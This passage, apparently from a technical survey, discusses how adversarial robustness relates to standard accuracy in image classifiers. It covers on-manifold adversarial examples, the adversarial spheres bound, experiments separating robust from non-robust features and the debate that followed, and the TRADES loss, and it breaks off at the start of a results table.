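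Stutz and colleagues varied the training set from 250 to 40,000 images to get networks of different accuracy, and trained five networks at each size. They plotted each network's test error (one minus its standard accuracy) against the attack's success rate, the share of correctly labelled test images that the attack made the network mislabel. They repeated this for several training methods, including ordinary adversarial training and on-manifold adversarial training, which makes its altered images with the on-manifold attack. In both kinds of adversarial training, they altered only half of the training images, whereas Mądry and colleagues altered all of them.

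### Leaving the manifold at a right angle

On FONTS, Stutz and colleagues searched for the manifold image closest to each regular adversarial example. This image was usually very close to the original test image, so the attack had moved almost at a right angle to the manifold. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours. Regular adversarial examples again lay clearly off the manifold, while on-manifold ones were hard to distinguish from test images.

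Their explanation is that a well-trained network has almost the same low loss on all the images on the manifold near a given one. The loss is then nearly flat along the manifold, so its gradient, which the attack follows, has to point away from the manifold. But this can only be approximately true, because the loss isn't flat near on-manifold adversarial examples.

The right angle is also less informative than it sounds. A FONTS image has 784 pixel values, but only six continuous numbers move it along the manifold, so a random change to the pixels would typically make an angle of about 85 degrees with that six-dimensional surface. Almost any change to an image leaves the manifold steeply, whether or not it fools a network. Yet random changes are far less harmful than adversarial ones, and Stutz and colleagues found that training networks on randomly altered images did little good. The experiment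 therefore shows where regular adversarial examples lie, but not why networks fail on them.

The result suggested defending a classifier by moving each incoming image back to the manifold before classifying it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes one such defence, DefenseGAN, which used a generative model to remove an attack's noise, and reports that a later method broke it by searching the generative model's manifold for worst-case changes. Moving an image to the manifold can't repair one that is already there, so a network also needs to classify images on the manifold correctly.

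### Mistakes on images the distribution can produce

On-manifold adversarial examples exist even on FONTS, where the manifold is exact and the altered image is certainly a picture of the same letter. The on-manifold attack succeeded more often against networks with higher test error. With an L2 version of PGD, the relationship was nearly linear on FONTS and EMNIST. It also held for convolutional networks of several designs and for multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolutions.

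This is partly true by definition, because an on-manifold adversarial example, like a test error, is an image that the distribution could have produced and that the network mislabels. But an attack also requires such images to lie close to correctly labelled ones, and the experiment indicates that they are closer, or more numerous, in less accurate networks.

At a given test error, the success rate depends heavily on which attack is used. On EMNIST, where most networks had test errors below 6%, the L2 version of PGD seems to have succeeded on no more than about 3% of images. An attack by Carlini and Wagner, which penalises large changes but sets no firm limit on them, succeeded on about half or more. Many accurate networks therefore had on-manifold errors that an attacker could reach from most images if allowed to make large enough changes.

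On-manifold adversarial training lowered test error, so here robustness and standard accuracy improved together. Details in the supplement make this gain less general, because the decoder supplies knowledge that ordinary training lacks. On FONTS, the decoder contains the exact rules by which the letters vary. For the learned manifolds, Stutz and colleagues describe one set of VAE-GANs per dataset, not one per training-set size, so a classifier trained on 250 images probably learned from a decoder trained on many more.

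Second, the gain disappeared when a single VAE-GAN for all classes replaced the class-specific models. Moving through its latent space can turn a 4 into a 9. Even with a smaller limit of 0.1 on latent changes, enough altered images crossed into another class that on-manifold training produced slightly less accurate classifiers than standard training on FONTS and EMNIST. The method therefore raises accuracy only if the altered images keep their true labels, which is hard to guarantee for photographs.

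### Nearly perfect classifiers of two spheres

A network can have on-manifold errors close to almost every input and still be nearly perfect on test data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first released as "Adversarial Spheres"), using an artificial dataset of points spread evenly over two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space. Points on the inner sphere, with radius 1, belong to one class, and points on the outer sphere, with radius 1.3, belong to the other.

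A classifier that puts its boundary at a distance of 1.15 from the centre makes no mistakes and withstands every L2 change smaller than 0.15, on or off the spheres. The distribution therefore allows both perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy, as in the separation theorem of Yang and colleagues.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more, where it made no errors. They then attacked it on the manifold, using PGD but rescaling the point after each step to return it to its sphere. They found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no mistakes.

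For this dataset, Gilmer and colleagues prove a limit on how far away the mistakes can be. It holds for every classifier, and in n dimensions it is approximately

average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(99%) is 2.33. For a classifier with 99% accuracy on the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is therefore at most 0.10.

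The proof uses isoperimetry. Among error regions of a given area, a round cap is the farthest, on average, from the rest of the sphere. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost to the equator and comes close to most points. Shrinking the cap increases the average distance very slowly. For it to rise from 0.10 to 0.21, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

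Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the nearest errors were about as far away as the limit allows. Networks as different as a one-layer design and an eight-layer one with 29 million parameters followed the same curve, which is the strongest support for the claim that on-manifold robustness depends on test error. On such data, most points are close to an error even when test accuracy is excellent.

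### Why training misses the perfect boundary

To investigate why networks don't learn the perfect classifier that exists for the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues studied a network with a single hidden layer that squares its inputs. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, described by 500 coefficients. If all of them lie between 0.59 and 1, the boundary fits between the spheres and the network makes no mistakes.

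This network found a perfect boundary when trained on 50 million points. When it was trained on one million, 325 of its 500 coefficients were wrong, yet its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. (A figure in the same paper gives 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹.) For a typical point, the errors from coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out, but an attacker can move the point in a direction where they don't.

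A shortage of data is only one cause of adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues also trained the squaring network from a perfect boundary. Its average loss fell further, but adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps, because minimizing the usual loss doesn't require a boundary to be right everywhere. In 2,000 dimensions, a version with half the hidden units needed for a perfect boundary still had estimated error rates of 10⁻²¹ and 10⁻⁹ on the two spheres. Being right everywhere thus took much more capacity than being right almost everywhere, as Nakkiran's argument about complexity would predict.

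*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows that a different method, based on the distances between data points, needs only a modest sample. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. A small attack hardly changes a point's distances to hundreds of random others, so a classifier that uses these distances is nearly perfect even under attack. The data alone therefore do not explain why ordinary networks have difficulty with the spheres.

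### How far the spheres resemble photographs

The theorem assumes that points are spread evenly over a high-dimensional surface, but image classes are probably much more concentrated. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) calculates the effect of concentration on a sphere in 100 dimensions. When one class occupies a small region and the other is spread evenly over the rest, many points of the spread-out class lie near the equator, so a classifier eventually fails on them as the perturbation budget grows. A simple classifier is quite robust when both classes are concentrated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain adversarial examples on real images by itself.

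Gilmer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of the digits and whose average L2 distance from a digit is about 6.6. An ordinary convolutional network had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away. MNIST's geometry would therefore permit much more robustness at the same standard accuracy.

They obtained the distant region by cutting MNIST along a direction in which digits vary widely. Cutting along a direction in which digits hardly vary gave a second imaginary region, which contained only 0.01% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 0.084. A classifier that erred only in this second region would make one hundredth as many mistakes as one that erred only in the distant region, but an attacker could cause a mistake with a change almost 80 times smaller. Test error on MNIST is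 therefore a poor measure of robustness to regular attacks, because a mistake in a direction in which the data hardly vary barely lowers accuracy.

### When every network already fails

Stutz and colleagues offer more direct evidence that regular robustness and accuracy are unrelated. As larger training sets reduced test error, the success rate of regular attacks stayed roughly constant. In the abstract they conclude only that the two goals are "not necessarily contradicting", but in the supplement they call regular robustness independent of generalisation.

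Stutz and colleagues report that regular attacks on the perceptrons succeeded nearly 100% of the time whatever the test error, except against adversarially trained networks. They describe this as a more pronounced version of their result, but it is weak evidence, because an attack that fools every network almost every time would show the same constant success rate whether accurate networks were somewhat more robust, somewhat less robust or no different. For the convolutional networks on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they put the usual success rate at 80% or higher, which leaves a little more room for a trend to appear.

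The supplement includes weaker attacks, which could in principle avoid the problem. In a transfer attack, the attacker fools a different network and reuses the altered images. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this cut the success rate to 10% or less, which put the line near the bottom of the scale. The results also varied widely, and Stutz and colleagues call the pattern much less pronounced there.

The L2 attacks are a better test because their success rates were lower than those of the L-infinity attack. Stutz and colleagues still found these rates roughly constant for networks without adversarial training. The plots for FONTS run from about 20% to 100%, but that range also has to cover the adversarially trained networks, so the others may still have been close to 100%. The L2 results make it less likely that saturation fully explains the constant rates, but they don't rule out a moderate trend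 in either direction.

A better measure would be the smallest change that fools each network, as in Su and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet. That measure has no ceiling, so it would show whether fooling more accurate networks takes slightly larger or smaller changes. Stutz (2019) published the code and data for the experiments, so anyone could rerun them with this measure or with a series of smaller budgets.

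### The exception for adversarial training

Whenever Stutz and colleagues state that the attack success rate is roughly constant, they add "with the exception of regular adversarial training". This exception is large because adversarially trained networks are the only ones in the study that resist regular attacks to a useful degree.

With the same number of images, adversarial training gave lower standard accuracy than standard training, but it matched standard training when given roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many. By that estimate, adversarial training on 40,000 images gives about the same standard accuracy as standard training on 20,000 to 27,000. This fits the view that too few images cause at least part of the gap. It is hard to reconcile with a large conflict between accuracy and robustness in the distributions of letters, digits and clothes, because extra data wouldn't remove such a conflict.

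The estimate comes from adversarial training on an equal mix of altered and unaltered images, using easy datasets of small images on which standard accuracy is high and extra images soon stop helping. Stutz and colleagues also tried two variants of the training on FONTS and EMNIST. One altered every training image, and the other stopped each attack as soon as the network changed its label for the image. The second variant, which used the weaker attack, gave higher standard accuracy and less robustness. They could therefore still trade standard accuracy for robustness by adjusting the strength of the attack, even with the data and the network fixed.

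They argue that adversarial training is a harder problem because the network has to learn both to tell letters apart and to recognize which of the many directions off the manifold are dangerous, and these directions look like random noise. That would use up data, capacity or both. It would also explain why the same variants made little difference to accuracy in on-manifold training, where the altered images are further examples of the original task.

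### ImageNet pictures on an exact manifold

Images of letters and clothes have little of the texture found in photographs, and many fragile patterns may be textures. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) repeated part of the experiment with more realistic images. They selected 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes and trained StyleGAN, a generative model that produces detailed images, on the training photographs. They then replaced every photograph with the closest image StyleGAN could generate to create a dataset called OM-ImageNet. It has varied textures and poses, and its manifold is known exactly because StyleGAN generated every image.

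The experiment compared five ways of training a ResNet-50. One of them, dual manifold adversarial training, is the paper's own proposal and minimizes the sum of the loss on images altered in pixel space and the loss on images altered in latent space. The table gives standard accuracy and accuracy under attack on the test images. The pixel attacks, which included 50-step PGD, had an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every one. The latent attack was 50-step PGD with a budget of 0.02.

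| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under pixel attacks | Accuracy under latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Adversarial, in pixels | 73.31% | 38.80% | 7.23% |
| On-manifold, one attack step | 80.77% | 0.01% | 20.19% |
| On-manifold, five attack steps | 78.10% | 0.10% | 27.53% |
| Dual manifold | 77.96% | 36.66% | 20.53% |

On-manifold training raised standard accuracy by 3.4 to 6.1 points, so this result of Stutz and colleagues also holds for images with realistic textures. The training gave no protection against pixel attacks. The attack again fooled the standard network every time, so that network's robust accuracy was already zero and could not fall as standard accuracy rose.

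Of the two on-manifold networks, the one trained with five attack steps instead of one had higher accuracy under the latent attack (27.5% against 20.2%) but lower standard accuracy (78.1% against 80.8%). This doesn't fit the idea that on-manifold robustness is simply generalisation. One possible reason is that the stronger attack more often changed what the picture showed. Lin and colleagues trained a single StyleGAN on all ten classes, and Stutz and colleagues had found that such a shared generator lets altered images cross into another class. On-manifold training still helped on OM-ImageNet, perhaps because the latent budget was small enough to keep most images in their own class.

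Dual manifold training bears most directly on the accuracy gap. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it gained 4.7 points of standard accuracy and lost 2.1 points of robust accuracy under pixel attacks. It also beat standard training by 3.2 points, but the standard network did not benefit from the generator, so on-manifold training with five attack steps is a fairer baseline. Adding pixel attacks to that baseline raised robust accuracy from 0.1% to 36.7% and lowered standard accuracy by 0.14 points, or about ten test images. It also lowered accuracy under the latent attack by 7 points.

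On this dataset, a network became robust to pixel attacks with almost no loss of standard accuracy when it also trained on the manifold. The gap in standard accuracy between standard and adversarial training was only 1.4 points to begin with. Part of the improvement may come from the extra images, since dual manifold training uses two altered copies of each image and the other methods use one. But random changes to latent codes did not help on FONTS or EMNIST, so extra images alone are unlikely to explain it. Lin and colleagues trained every network for at most 20 passes through the data, and longer training might have changed how the methods ranked. They measured robustness with PGD and related gradient attacks, and AutoAttack might give lower figures.

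OM-ImageNet images are copies made by a generator, and they lack any detail StyleGAN could not reproduce. Some of that detail could be fragile patterns that help an ordinary network on real photographs and that robust training stops it from using. The small gap on OM-ImageNet might therefore understate the gap on the originals. Lin and colleagues did test the networks on natural photographs and report improvements similar to those on OM-ImageNet. On OM-ImageNet, dual manifold training also gave about 10 points more accuracy than ordinary adversarial training against attacks absent from training, such as artificial fog and L2 changes.

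### Learning the manifold with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, have since become a standard way to produce realistic pictures. They might supply better manifolds for such experiments. The theory in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Shen, Hsieh and He, 2026) gives some reason to expect this, though it doesn't involve classifiers.

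Learning a whole distribution on a k-dimensional manifold is extremely slow because the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/k) for N training images. With k = 40, a million images would reduce the error by only about 30% compared with a single image, ignoring constants. Shen and colleagues prove that a diffusion model can learn where a smooth manifold lies much faster, with an error that shrinks nearly as fast as the error of an average does with more data. The model can do this before it has learned how common each kind of image is.

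An on-manifold attack mainly requires knowing where the manifold is, so a diffusion model might be accurate enough for one long before it matches the full distribution of photographs. However, the proof assumes a sufficiently smooth manifold, and photographs may not form one, because an object that moves behind another disappears at a sharp edge. Knowing the manifold of all images also does not show where one class ends and the next begins, so an experimenter would still have to ensure that altering an image does not change its true class. FONTS guarantees this by construction, while the VAE-GANs achieved it only with a separate model for each class.

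## Experiments that separate robust from non-robust features

The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues proved depends on weak features that together predict the label but can be reversed by an attacker. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such features in photographs by altering the training images. They built one dataset in which mainly robust features predict the label and others in which mainly non-robust features do, then trained ordinary networks on each.

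### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data distribution. One feature might measure how furry an object looks. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1:

- A feature is useful if E [ y · f(x) ] is above zero, so that it agrees with the label on average.
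- A useful feature is robust if E [ min y · f(x + δ) ] is also above zero, with the minimum over every permitted change δ.
- A useful feature is non-robust if this average under attack is below zero.

If a feature's average agreement with the label is 0.3 on unaltered images and −0.5 under attack, a classifier that uses it becomes more accurate on unaltered images but less accurate under attack. Standard training favours any feature that predicts the label, robust or not, so ordinary networks should use both kinds.

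### Keeping what a robust network uses

To build their robust dataset from CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training with an L2 budget of 0.5. The network's second-to-last layer reduces an image x to a list of numbers g(x), and its last layer weighs these numbers to choose a class. For each training image x, they then:

1. picked another training image at random, whatever its class
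2. changed it over 1,000 gradient steps to bring the robust network's numbers for it as close as possible to g(x)
3. gave the result x's label.

If x is a frog and the starting image is a truck, the robust network treats the result much like the frog. Whatever remains of the truck doesn't help predict "frog", because the starting image was chosen at random. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one.

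The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images. Robust accuracy is under PGD with the L2 budget shown.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 0.25 | Robust accuracy, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, robust dataset started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
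| Standard, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust dataset gave a network that kept about 48% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.25. Other architectures gave similar results, and increasing the attack to as many as 2,500 steps made little difference, though AutoAttack didn't exist yet and might have given lower figures. Standard training therefore doesn't make networks fragile on every dataset.

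The new network is still much less robust than the one used to construct the dataset. When the dataset's images were constructed starting from noise, the new network's robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.25 was 77.33% on the training images, 62.49% on new images made the same way and 48.27% on real test images. Some of the shortfall comes from overfitting and some from the difference between constructed and real images.

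Robust features also allow a higher standard accuracy than 85.40%, since the adversarially trained network reaches 90.83% with the features that the dataset imitates. The construction method evidently loses information, because even the control dataset, which is meant to keep everything an ordinary network uses, lowers standard accuracy by 7.6 points.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

For the opposite test, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to alter each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, and then labelled it with that class. They limited each change to an L2 norm of 0.5, too small for people to notice. In a random-label dataset, they drew each target at random. In a shifted-label dataset, the target was always the next class in the list, so they labelled every cat "deer" and every deer "dog".

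They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. Standard accuracy was 63.3% after training on random labels and 43.7% after training on shifted labels, compared with 10% for guessing.

The shifted-label result is surprising because every training label looks wrong. A person who learned the classes from this dataset would call every cat a deer and get every test image wrong, but the network gave the shifted answer for only 16.2% of test images. It must have learned from the faint changes, and those changes must include patterns found in real deer, or they wouldn't have helped it recognise deer. When an adversarially trained network supplied the changes instead, the new network was right only 5.8% of the time and gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time.

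The classifiers also generalized to CIFAR-10.1, a later test set with a slightly different distribution, where accuracy was 55% after training with random labels and 44% after training with shifted ones. On Restricted ImageNet the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, but these are harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in that dataset. Unless the test set was balanced, always answering "dog" would be right about 58% of the time.

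Ilyas and colleagues also suggest that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others because different networks learn similar non-robust features. When they tested five architectures, those that learned most from the shifted-label dataset were also the easiest to fool with attacks made for another network.

### Whether robust features are enough

The shifted-label experiment supports the view that non-robust features carry real information. A classifier that can't use them would then lose standard accuracy unless robust features supply the same information. The experiment doesn't show whether robust features do, because a feature can predict the label well on its own even if other features already provide the same information.

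Ilyas and colleagues give a theoretical example of each case. In the first, the classes follow two normal distributions. Suppose one feature has a mean of ±1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of ±0.2 and a variance of 0.01. The best classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance, 1 and 20, and has a standard accuracy of 98.7%. In their analysis, robust training makes the classifier behave as if each variance v were larger:

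v becomes v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

Here 1/λ grows with the perturbation budget. If 1/λ is 0.1, the variances become 1.19 and 0.137, so the second feature's weight falls from 20 to about 1.5 and standard accuracy falls to 90.8%. The second feature contains information that the first lacks, so relying on it less lowers accuracy.

In the other example, one feature separates the classes perfectly and with a wide margin, while another is predictive but fragile. Standard training produces a classifier that relies on both features and is therefore vulnerable. Robust training produces one that ignores the fragile feature and is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. A network with standard training would be vulnerable in either example, so tracing its vulnerability to non-robust features doesn't show which example photographs resemble.

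Ilyas and colleagues add that robust training should need more images because it discards part of the information in each one. Some of the accuracy gap could therefore come from too little data, even if robust features would be enough in principle.

### Leaked features and attacks that teach nothing

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, along with replies from its authors. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the main results with their own code.

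Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the attacks had added faint traces of robust features. An attack that pushes an image towards "ship" might make it slightly bluer, and with random labels nothing else in the dataset contradicts that clue. Goh trained a classifier on the random-label dataset using only ten provably robust linear features, and it got 23.5% accuracy on real images. The total for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, though Goh gives 88%, which seems to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. More complex robust features might have leaked more. On the shifted-label dataset the same method gave 6.81%, which is below chance, so that dataset is safer evidence. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, say that they designed the shifted-label dataset partly for this reason.

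Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that carry no such information. The method changes an image until one network assigns it to the target class, while ten other networks trained on the same data still assign it to the original class. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled the network they were built against 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD attacks.

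Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment. The table shows how often the resulting networks gave the correct class for unaltered test images and how often they gave the next class in the list, which is the answer a network would give if it had learned from the visible content of the training images.

| Changes to the training images | Correct class | Next class |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, PGD, L2 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
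| Nakkiran, PGD, L2 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, new attack, L2 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, new attack, L-infinity 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With the new attack, the network learned almost nothing from the changes, so some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. The result with ordinary PGD also varies a good deal. Engstrom and colleagues reply that networks trained on their dataset follow the non-robust features more often than the visible ones, but in Nakkiran's L-infinity version, the visible features were followed more often.

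Nakkiran also gives an artificial dataset whose classes are nearly impossible to confuse. Every image is all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands L-infinity changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after a single pass through the data. But after it had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels too, a change of 0.01 could fool it on almost every test image. The vulnerability here came from overfitting to wrong labels, and avoiding it would not reduce standard accuracy.

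Engstrom and colleagues respond that they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the flaws of individual networks won't remove those. Nobody has measured how much of a network's vulnerability comes from useful features and how much from its own flaws, so the accuracy gap remains unexplained.

### Problems with the definition

The formal definition of a non-robust feature is broader than the experiments suggest. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that mixing a robust feature with a fragile one that predicts nothing can produce a feature that fits the definition. The mixture predicts the label because of its robust part, and an attacker can reverse it through its fragile part. A classifier could use the robust part alone without losing accuracy. Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, arguing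 that every distribution has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that gives the same values on all the images the distribution can produce.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows mixtures, but argue that their experiment excludes them. In the shifted-label dataset, an attack on a mixture would reverse only the useless part. The robust part would stay tied to the wrong label, so a network that relied on the mixture would fail on real images. Goh agrees that the experiment distinguishes the two cases and considers finding a better definition an open problem.

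Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that the experiment is a special case of learning from another network's errors. Wallace trained a network only on unaltered images that another network had mislabelled, and it too did better than chance on correctly labelled ones. Engstrom and colleagues suggest how this could happen. If a network has learned that frogs often appear on green backgrounds, it may label a horse in a field "frog", and a new network trained on such mistakes will learn to connect green with frogs. Because a green background can be a robust feature, learning from labels that look wrong isn't alone evidence of non-robust features. The evidence for non-robust features comes from the small size of the changes and the consistently misleading content of the shifted-label images.

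### Fragile details of robust patterns

Non-robust features may be less separate from robust ones than the two kinds of dataset suggest. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguish fragile features that are artefacts of a dataset from "entangled" ones, which, like the texture of a dog's nose, are small parts of larger, robust patterns.

To look for entangled features, they trained networks on random-label and shifted-label datasets, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and tested them on images rebuilt from the features of robust networks. If robust and non-robust features had nothing in common, a network that had learned only non-robust features should do no better than chance on these images.

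On CIFAR-10, the random-label network scored 21.4% to 23.4% on images rebuilt from networks with L2 budgets between 1/16 and 1. Goh got about the same score from leaked robust features alone, so this is weak evidence. The shifted-label network scored 11.1% to 14.3%, slightly above the 10% expected from guessing. Springer and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because the visible content in that network's training set trained it to give wrong answers. They found higher scores on a nine-class version of ImageNet, including 21.8% to 24.4% for the shifted-label network. If dogs dominate the test images, though, a tendency to answer "dog" could account for some of this.

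Entanglement would reduce the standard accuracy lost to robustness if the larger pattern already identified the object. A robust network could recognise a dog by its shape without using the texture of its nose, but it would still lose accuracy on photographs that show little more than the nose.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features are useful outside the setting in which networks learn them. They transferred these features to methods that learn from images without labels, including contrastive learning, which trains a network to match different views of the same image, and masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden parts. They found non-robust features far less useful there than robust or natural ones, and concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

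This doesn't rule out a loss of standard accuracy, because nearly all the classifiers in this debate learn from labels, and a shortcut that works on the test set still raises their score. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on robust features without labels had little robustness under AutoAttack. Removing non-robust features from the data may therefore not be enough to make a network robust.

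### What rebuilt datasets can't show about images

All these datasets were made using trained networks to select what to keep or change. They can show which patterns a network responds to, whether another network can learn those patterns and whether the patterns help on new images, but not everything that a photograph contains. If the adversarially trained ResNet-50 missed some robust patterns in photographs, its robust dataset probably lacks them too, and low accuracy on that dataset wouldn't be evidence that such patterns don't exist.

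The experiments also don't show what the fragile patterns are. They could be real properties of deer that people can't see, or traces left by collecting and processing the photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether such patterns are real aspects of the world, and suggests that people may miss them because their eyesight is limited or because they can't grasp fine detail spread across an image. If the patterns are traces of data collection, ignoring them would lower accuracy on the benchmark but might not matter for photographs from elsewhere. The CIFAR-10.1 result makes quirks of a single test set an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out traces that both test sets share.

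### Fragile features that mislead

In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim that non-robust features can also cause mistakes on unaltered photographs. They tested pairs of networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and counted the images that only one network in each pair labelled correctly. The table gives their results for ResNet-50.

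| L2 budget in adversarial training | Only the ordinary network right | Only the robust network right | Standard accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,803 (7.6%) | 2,317 (4.6%) | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 5,002 (10.0%) | 2,140 (4.3%) | 5.7 points |
| 3 | 8,463 (16.9%) | 1,807 (3.6%) | 13.3 points |

The accuracy gap is the share of images that only the ordinary network gets right minus the share that only the robust network gets right. It widens with the perturbation budget mainly because the robust network fails on more images that the ordinary network gets right. Zhang and colleagues call the images that only the robust network gets right "jammed", and attribute the ordinary network's mistakes on them to misleading non-robust features. Across 17 robust networks, including vision transformers, between 3.1% and 5.3% of images were jammed.

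They tested this explanation on the 2,140 jammed images from the pair with a budget of 1. Filtering out fine detail raised the ordinary network's accuracy on them from 0% to 31.8%. The same filter lowered its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on images that both networks had labelled correctly. A stronger filter lowered its accuracy to 23.7% on images that only it had labelled correctly.

When Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% from the edges, 738 images left the jammed group and 873 new ones joined it. They also copied the fine detail of jammed images onto images that both networks had labelled correctly. The ordinary network repeated its original mistake in only 0.17% of cases. They conclude that fine detail misleads a network only when it lines up with the rest of the image.

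Much of this could happen without any misleading features. The ordinary network's accuracy on jammed images is zero by definition, so altering them can only raise it. If the network got many of them wrong by a narrow margin, a filter or a small crop would correct some of those mistakes and cause new ones on other images. Two ordinary networks trained from different random starting points would also disagree on some images, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison. The transplant result is hard to interpret because both networks found the receiving images easy. Also, 0.17% is close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

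Even if their explanation is right, non-robust features helped the ordinary network on 5,002 images and misled it on only 2,140. A classifier that ignored only the misleading features could be more accurate than either network. Using whichever network is right on each image would give 80.4% standard accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network and 70.4% for the robust one, although combining any two networks that make different mistakes could produce this kind of gain.

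## Experiments that train for the two goals separately

Adversarial training minimises a single loss, measured on attacked images, so standard accuracy is only a by-product. Several groups have instead tried to train for robustness and standard accuracy separately, using two terms in the loss, two sets of normalisation layers, or two networks whose outputs they combine. Separating the goals should recover any part of the accuracy gap that arises because training combines them badly, but it would not help a single classifier do better at both if the data distribution caused the whole gap.

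### Two terms in the loss

TRADES is the best-known method of this kind. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derive it from an identity:

robust error = standard error + boundary error

Standard error is one minus standard accuracy, and robust error is one minus robust accuracy. Boundary error is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. A classifier with 90% standard accuracy and 55% robust accuracy has a standard error of 10%, a boundary error of 35% and a robust error of 45%.

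In their artificial example, the two parts conflict completely. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the labels alternate between adjacent strips of width ε. The Bayes-optimal classifier follows the strips and makes no standard errors, but an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% on both measures, and no classifier has a lower robust error. The example depends on classes that touch everywhere, whereas Yang and colleagues measured a separation between classes in photographs.

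TRADES gives each part of the error its own term:

min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ], with ‖δ‖ at most ε

Here f(x) is the set of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. The first term compares the network's prediction on the unaltered image with the label. The second compares its predictions on the altered and unaltered images. If the network mislabels an unaltered cat as a dog, the second term rewards predicting "dog" on the altered image too, and only the first term rewards predicting "cat". The objective of Mądry and colleagues has a single term, which compares the prediction on the altered image with the true label. Because the second term of TRADES doesn't use the label, it can also be computed on unlabelled images, an idea that robust self-training develops.

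The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for different values of the weight β, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD attack.

| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
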